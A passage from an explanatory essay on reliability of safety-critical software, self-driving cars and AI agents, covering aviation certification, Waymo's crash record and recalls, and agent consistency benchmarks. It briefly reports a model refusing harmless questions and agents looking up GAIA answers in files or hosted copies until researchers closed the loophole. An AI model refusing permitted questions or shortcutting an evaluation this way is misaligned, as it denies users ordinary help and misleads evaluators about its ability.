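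That explains why an office program can be good enough with thousands of faults. It is less reassuring for an airliner, where a single failure may be fatal. Hoare described programs that checked the records in telephone exchanges and repaired suspicious ones. They raised the time between crashes from hours to months but occasionally lost a call, and he did not recommend them for air traffic control.

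Aircraft designers therefore try not to depend on any one complex program. Rushby describes a common design in which a complex program flies the aircraft or manages its fuel while a much simpler one, the monitor, detects danger and triggers a recovery. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on its wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures. This approach relies far less on software diversity than voting does, because the programs' outputs only have to differ when one is wrong, and the aircraft can land safely without either program.

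Britain's nuclear regulator took a similar view in the early 1990s. Its guidelines did not let plant designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers had to get any further safety from separate mechanisms.

Rushby and Littlewood showed that engineers can bound the chance that a complex program and its monitor both fail by multiplying the program's failure rate by the probability that the monitor contains any fault. This works because a perfect monitor handles every input, so whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on which inputs make the complex program fail. Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of programs that vote, because those programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. If the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the combined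 chance of failure is at most one in 100 million.

The weak point is the monitor's figure of one in 10,000, which is an expert's judgement because nobody can measure it. Rushby thought it believable for a small program that engineers had formally verified with a machine-checked proof. His main worry, which Brooks had raised before him, was that the specification might be wrong. AI has recently made machine-checked proofs much easier to write, but the specification could still be wrong.

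### Rules for the process

Regulators do not ask manufacturers to measure the failure rate of flight software. The industry guidelines for airborne software have said since 1985 that available methods cannot measure this rate reliably enough. The guidelines instead specify how manufacturers must develop and check the software, with stricter levels of rules where a failure would do more harm. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, used these levels, and its 2011 successor, DO-178C, keeps them.

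| Level | Worst result of a failure | Rate expected of the system, per hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |

The extra objective at level A is more thorough testing of the program's decisions. Suppose the engines may reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level B, one test in which the reversers deploy and one in which they don't are enough to cover that decision. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they must include a case with the lever pulled in the air and another with the lever untouched on the ground.

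Rushby pointed out that nothing in the guidelines shows that such steps reduce the failure rate a hundredfold from one level to the next. The practice is accepted, and its good results are better evidence for it. If an aircraft type flew 10 million hours a year for 30 years without a crash caused by its software, the rule of three would support a rate below one such crash in 100 million hours, based on 300 million hours of flight. That limit is still ten times the target rate, and it holds only if the software stayed the same throughout.

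Aircraft manufacturers prefer to change a proven design slowly, in small steps, because most of the old evidence stays relevant after each one. Littlewood and Strigini thought this practice clearly desirable but not proof that failures will be rare, since a small change to software can have large effects.

Airlines and crews also report incidents that hurt nobody, and investigators publish what they find, so a rare fault in one aircraft can lead to a fix across the fleet. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 off Western Australia twice pitched down violently and injured more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers could filter out a single spike, but not two that arrived 1.2 seconds apart. Investigators knew of no other case in some 28 million flight hours, and Airbus changed the software.

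### When the specification is wrong

The A330's computers followed their design, but the design did not cover one case. Rushby considered omissions like this the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, because most checks only compare the software with its requirements.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious recent example. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep angles, and added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle grew too steep. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

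The MCAS code did what Boeing had specified, so more thorough testing against the specification would have found nothing, and a formal proof would have confirmed that the software met it. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, and assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. MCAS was a small function that caused harm by acting when it should have done nothing, a kind of failure Rushby had thought generally less dangerous than failing to act when needed. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each event.

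### Machine-learned parts in aircraft

Conventional aviation rules suit machine learning badly. Developers of flight software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and check that their tests exercise all of that code. A neural network that finds runways in camera images has no line of code that defines a runway. Its behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and the program that applies them is mostly repeated multiplication, so a handful of images may exercise every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) nevertheless see good reasons to use machine learning, including the problem of seeing in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

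The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI that begin with the less risky uses. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels. At level 0, AI only processes information, with no link to decisions. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. Applicants must show that their training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and must monitor the system for declining performance once it is in service. The agency also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, as the MAX illustrates.

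In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications, which Unmanned Airspace reports cover levels 1 and 2. They apply to systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Specifications for generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are to come later. EASA published further draft guidance in June 2026, and by September it was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

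In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first products to warn pilots of a runway overrun and later ones to detect other aircraft. A warning system whose failure is no worse than "major" needs a failure rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airliners could log in a year by running the system without acting on its output. Statistical testing can therefore show that a neural network is reliable enough for functions of this kind, but not for a whole flight-control system.

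The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aerospace standards, began work on it in 2019 and was aiming to publish it in June 2026. The document is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* listing gives a later date of 31 December 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also starts with low-risk uses, and it separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the Department of Transportation's library, evaluates the available ways of checking such systems and finds that it is still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

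The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It applies to aircraft indirectly, by amending the EU's main aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal to add the Act's requirements to aviation rules. For other sectors, the duties were due to begin in August 2026. In June 2026, EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* that the EU Council had approved changes to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that these changes postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

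In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that changes to the EU AI Act took machinery out of its directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The forklift keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. An airline would have to report such an incident, and investigators would have flight data to work from.

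## Self-driving cars from demonstration to dependable service

Aviation regulators are admitting machine learning first where a failure does little harm, but companies that build self-driving cars have used it from the start where a failure can kill. Their software relies on neural networks trained on many recorded scenes to find pedestrians, vehicles and lanes in the sensor data and to predict how other road users will move. Google began testing such cars in 2009, and US companies must now report their crashes to a regulator, so self-driving cars have the longest public record of any learned system in safety-critical use.

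### From a desert race to paid rides

In October 2005 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a 132-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and five finished. In the previous year's race, no vehicle had covered eight miles. The 2005 course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford, later started Google's self-driving project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

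Self-driving cars looked nearly finished in demonstrations on real streets long before the service was ready. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that a Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was very close. He dates the first demonstrations to 1986, when a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads.

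Executives made the same mistake in public. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless ride service by 2021, and Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year.

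In October 2020, Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. That was 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck, 15 after the desert race and about six after Karpathy's ride. By early 2023, its cars had still driven only a million miles without a human driver, with two collisions serious enough for a police report (Waymo, 2023). Weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

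Two of Waymo's main rivals dropped out after serious accidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo is the most successful company in the field, so the next newcomer's record would probably be worse.

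### The calculation of 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the policy research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (by the rule of three, 3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The study concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

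They were right about test-driving, but a paid service builds up miles much faster. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 51 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

However, the calculation assumes that nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of blame. Counting this death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

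The website Driverless Future argued in 2016 that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the figure to 291 million miles. Counting crashes from each car's perspective would lower it. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one in 100. A company's fleet is like one of those cars, because it mostly collides with vehicles it doesn't own. A fleet that drove exactly as well as people would therefore have more fatal crashes per mile than the national figure suggests, so RAND's test is somewhat stricter than requiring the fleet to match human drivers.

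Showing that driverless cars are safer than people usually takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20 percent lower than people's would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Their calculation uses a bell curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. For a fleet 80 percent safer than people, for example, their formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than a fleet with no deaths at all would need. Counting deaths exactly gives about 580 million miles, over which the fleet could have at most two deaths. At its present pace, Waymo would cover that distance by about the end of 2027.

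One way around the problem is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reasoning that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the driverless cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

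### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo's published figures follow Bishop's approach and are meant to meet Thomas's condition. They cover all the company's driverless miles on ordinary streets up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Someone had any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
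| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The estimated reduction in serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 percent.

Waymo calculated human crash rates from police reports and traffic counts in the areas where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary from place to place. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 percent that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

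The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it is a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims across 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving 2018 to 2021 models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

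Waymo's staff did most of this research, although it has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can repeat the analysis, because the crash counts come from public reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for releasing the data, but that doesn't mean he endorsed its conclusions. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies self-driving safety, has long argued that a low rate of minor crashes can't show whether robotaxis will cause fewer deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

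Much of Waymo's remaining risk appears to lie in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. The reduction was much larger for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo doesn't say who was at fault, but a careful driver has much less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front.

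### Faults that only a large fleet reveals

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. This was a regression, because the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

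Waymo knew of 12 police citations from seven weeks of driving by about 3,000 cars. A test fleet of 100 cars would have received 0.4 citations on average over the same period, so its operator would probably have seen nothing wrong. Waymo sent a correction to every car between 5 and 17 November 2025.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened afterwards. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says the agency will also look for the causes. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026.

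In at least one of the later incidents, a person made the crucial mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

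Two other recalls concern situations that a small fleet would rarely encounter. On faster roads, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed for a flooded lane but didn't stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). They could also enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, a fault that NHTSA lists for 3,871 vehicles.

Some accidents may involve no fault. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. It is harder to determine whether a careful human driver would have slowed down more, with children and a crossing guard in view, than whether the software worked as designed.

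### Tesla's record

Tesla instead developed driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), that work on most kinds of road but require a person at the wheel to watch and be ready to take over. A crash with either system switched on may be the fault of the car, its driver or someone else, and the public record often doesn't show which. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more deadly crashes from redacted federal filings. A month earlier, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described a crash that killed a man, for which the published data were also redacted.

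Tesla says that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic, disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, which counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026 that involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems. By Motorhead's reckoning, crashes rose by 186 percent in a year on city streets and 160 percent on highways, faster than the miles driven. The share of miles driven on city streets also rose, from 36 to 42 percent, but that shift can't explain the whole increase because crashes rose steeply on both kinds of road. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and neither comparison matches drivers street by street as Waymo's does.

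Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. It opens a review of a petition that alleges the robotaxis speed past schools and includes three videos as evidence.

The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four occurred in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, and the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. A failure rate can't be calculated from the eight crashes without the number of miles driven. Minor bumps are also common in this kind of data. Of the Waymo crashes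 for which the company calculated a change in speed, about 41 percent involved a change of less than one mile an hour.

Remote workers can also cause crashes at Tesla. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla, in one of its filings, classed a robotaxi crash as a collision by a remote operator.

### Better models or an easier job

Waymo reached its present reliability partly by limiting where and when its cars drive. They run without a driver only inside areas it has chosen, in cities that get no appreciable snow. When Waymo discovers a fault, it can restrict them further. After the flooding fault, its interim remedy was tighter weather limits and updated maps, according to NHTSA. After the construction-zone fault, it stopped using freeways. It began returning to them on 25 June 2026 with software that recognises construction zones better, but also with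 advance information about planned roadworks and more help from remote staff, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*.

Occasional remote help can make a self-driving car much more reliable. If a car handles 999 situations in 1,000 correctly and asks a person about the other one, and the person is right 99 times in 100, together they fail once in 100,000 situations. This works only if the car detects that it needs help. When it doesn't, as when a car misjudged its position beside a school bus, the remote worker has no chance to intervene. Karpathy thinks companies have partly moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo says its remote staff only advise the car and that an outside audit confirmed its cars are autonomous.

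Waymo's cars carry laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. The extra sensors make the task easier. For example, a laser measures the distance to a pedestrian directly, so the network doesn't have to infer it from an image. But they also add cost, and Karpathy, who used to work for Tesla, thinks Tesla's approach will spread more easily.

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations that a car might not meet in millions of miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations covered only crashes that people had already had, and no human driver would have made the school-bus error for the same reason. That error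 came to light only through the fleet's own driving. Because Waymo can update every car at once, it spread both the faulty version and the correction across the fleet.

Better models must account for much of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, along with sensors and the absence of drunk or distracted driving. Narrowing the job doesn't explain the advantage, because the human benchmark comes from the same areas. Results from newer cities are consistent with this. Airbag crashes per million miles were 0.24 in Austin and 0.23 in Atlanta, slightly lower than the 0.30 in Phoenix, where the service began, although the Atlanta figure is based on about two crashes. Narrowing the job does help explain why Waymo could remove the driver in 2020, years before anyone had software that could drive everywhere.

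### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the progress from demonstration to product a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. Each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold and, in his view, takes the same amount of work. He recalled that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. If he is right, a demonstration that works nine times in ten represents only a small part of the work needed for a dependable product.

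The hypothesis is hard to test because companies don't publish how much effort they spend. The closest long-running data is the distance that test cars in California travel between takeovers by the safety driver. Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015, and Waymo's averaged about 30,000 in 2020. This 25-fold improvement, or 1.4 nines in five years, is roughly consistent with steady progress. The figures are rough because companies have some freedom to decide which takeovers to report.

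In 2021, as Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco, its average distance between disengagements fell to about 8,000 miles. The cars had probably not got worse, but they were driving on more difficult streets, and reliability gained on one set of roads does not fully carry over to another. A company that keeps adding cities and freeways may therefore have to work hard just to keep its failure rate level.

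Waymo's crash figures show no new nine, meaning a tenfold drop in the failure rate, in recent years. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers over its first 56.7 million miles, and the cumulative reduction over 271 million miles is 86 percent. If the rate had fallen tenfold after the first 56.7 million, the cumulative reduction would now be about 95 percent. For motorcyclists, the reduction was 82 percent both times. Other road users may be at fault in some of these crashes, and better software could not prevent all of those.

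Progress appears greatest for serious injuries. Waymo's reduction in crashes that cause them was 92 percent after 170 million miles and 95 percent after 271 million, but the later figure is based on about three crashes, so one more or fewer would change it noticeably. Cutting the rate by another factor of ten would mean about one such crash per 900 million miles. To confirm that rate with 95 percent confidence, Waymo would have to drive 2.7 billion miles without one, which would take about 13 years at its present pace.

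## AI agents given the same task several times

A researcher can give an AI agent the same task as often as the budget allows, whereas a self-driving car never meets exactly the same street scene twice. Repeating a task shows whether a success was typical or lucky, and it costs far less than driving billions of miles.

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999 percent, and its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Pass@k suits work where somebody can pick out the good attempt, such as searching for a proof that a computer then checks, while pass^k suits work where every attempt counts, such as paying refunds.

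The 59 percent figure holds only if the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. An agent that always solves 90 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 10 also has a 90 percent success rate, but its pass^5 is 90 percent. For any agent with that success rate, pass^5 is between 59 and 90 percent, depending on how its failures are spread across the tasks.

### Fifteen models, two sets of tasks

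Rabanser and colleagues revised their study of agent reliability for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The revised study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. The first is 165 questions from GAIA, which people find simple but which take web searches, file reading or calculation to answer. The second is 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The study left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

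To test consistency, Rabanser and colleagues had the agents attempt each task five times under identical conditions. To test robustness, they changed the conditions in three ways. They had a language model reword each instruction five times, with typos and abbreviations like a real user's. They made 20 percent of the agent's tool calls go wrong, for example with timeouts or server errors. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats. For predictability, they asked each agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. For safety, they had another language model search the records for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

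An agent that succeeds on a fraction *p* of its runs at a task gets an outcome consistency score of (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures in five also give 1, because the score measures only whether the result repeats.

The first preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five got the same consistency score as one that succeeded three times in five. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the researchers publish their scores.

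### What improved and what did not

The main pattern appears in the website's airline-task scores for three models, which come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching entries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
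| Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks solved every time, of 26 | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

The two rows that count tasks can be calculated from the other scores. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the published figures for these models exactly fit three runs and cannot come from five complete runs.

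Consistency hardly changed in two years. The number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five, while the success rate almost quadrupled. More accurate agents don't always score higher for consistency. An agent that succeeded on 83 percent of its runs scored only 0.77, according to Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose much the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. An agent that sometimes charges a card before it checks the stock, and sometimes afterwards, is harder to audit, and the problems it leaves if it stops halfway vary from run to run.

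Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved a great deal. An agent that says it is 90 percent sure and is right 55 percent of the time has a gap of 35 points. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33, an average gap of 67 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89, an average gap of 11 points.

Discrimination is an agent's ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The discrimination score is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination rose on the airline tasks but stayed flat or fell on GAIA.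 In Princeton University's *Benchmark* listing for GAIA, the least accurate agent, with 13 percent of answers right, scored 0.73 for discrimination, and the most accurate, with 79 percent, scored 0.57. Both had an outcome consistency of 0.84, because the least accurate agent failed so regularly.

The agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but the fault test was mild. In the published procedure, the software that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery, so only about 2 percent of calls end in an error that the agent has to handle. Reworded questions gave the agents more trouble. The agent with the highest overall reliability score on GAIA answered 68.5 percent of the original questions correctly but only about 53 percent of the reworded ones, which is 77 percent of its original accuracy.

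Newer models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. These safety results depend on a language model's judgement. Rabanser and colleagues keep them out of the overall score so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster.

### How large is the lag?

Complaints that reliability trails ability are older than AI agents. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. They found that newer models declined fewer questions than older ones and gave more wrong answers instead. The models they tested are now several generations old.

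The size of the lag that Rabanser and colleagues report depends on the scale used to measure reliability. Across both sets of tasks, the 15 agents range from 17 to 80 percent accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, each between 0 and 1, so large improvements near the top of the scale look small. If an agent's robustness rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the share of its successes that it loses under changed conditions falls tenfold, but its overall score rises by only 0.03.

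Measuring the distance from a perfect score avoids much of this problem. Between the least and the most accurate agents, the share of failed runs falls from 83 to 20 percent, a factor of about four. The distance from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of about two. Reliability still lags accuracy by this measure, but much less than it does in the raw scores.

By design, the scores also leave out how often an agent succeeds. An agent that goes from failing every task on all five runs to solving every task on all five keeps the same consistency score. On the airline tasks, the number an agent solved on every run rose from at most three to at least 18. For an airline that wanted to automate those tasks, that would be a huge gain in the ordinary sense of reliability.

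Rabanser and colleagues answer one version of this objection, that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that people keep devising harder ones. Until models are perfectly accurate, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. This reply is persuasive for work at the edge of what agents can do. It is weaker for a company with a fixed job, since better models may fail at that job so rarely that the pattern of failures matters little.

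They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas wants different ones each time. They suggest that such users give consistency less weight or none.

The findings are also limited because the researchers used only two sets of tasks and ran each with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. Their audit found that agents could sometimes look up the GAIA answers, in a file they could access or on websites that host copies, and the researchers closed these loopholes for the final version. The airline set is so small that the difference in consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to a single task, which makes it weak evidence of either stagnation or progress.

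None of these scores is the kind of failure rate that aviation regulators specify. To state such a rate, an engineer has to define a failure and describe the conditions of use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do either for an agent that may open any web page and receive any request.

### Easy questions, sixteen right answers

Consistency is easier to interpret on questions that a system should never get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, written at Google in 136 families of four close variants. One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

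Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. If one of the six is wrong, the chance is one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers leave it out. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single try and averaged 86 percent on the 16-answer test. Small differences between models on a single try became large on the 16-answer test. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and 29.4 on the second. Refusals explain 4.4 of those points, since Opus 5.5 declined to answer some harmless questions and each refusal counted as a failure.

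If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a model with 97 percent accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only 61 percent of the time. The best models do much better because their errors cluster on a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

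Run-to-run variation has almost disappeared in the strongest model. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8 percent chance of answering a question correctly once and a 97.5 percent chance of answering it correctly in all four attempts. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 96.8 and 94.9 percent. Consistency has improved along with ability, at least on short, easy questions, and most of the remaining failures are on questions the model consistently gets wrong. These failures are easier to deal with than random errors because testers can find them and users can learn to avoid them.

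The exam probably overstates how often models fail on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong. Volunteers without a calculator or other tools correctly answered 91 percent of the questions they tried, which is worse than the best models. Nobody measured how often a person would give 16 right answers.

Models from different companies share many blind spots. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared mistakes in much the same way. As with their programs, a vote among several models would help less than it would if their errors were independent.

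About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Extra reasoning time fixed few of these errors, though it fixed many others. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score on the 16-answer test rose from 55 to 98 percent for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent for image questions.

### Why identical runs differ

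Part of the variation comes from the computers that run the models. A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, scoring each possible next one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the top-scoring option. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever possible, so that the agent always took the top option, and still got different results between runs.

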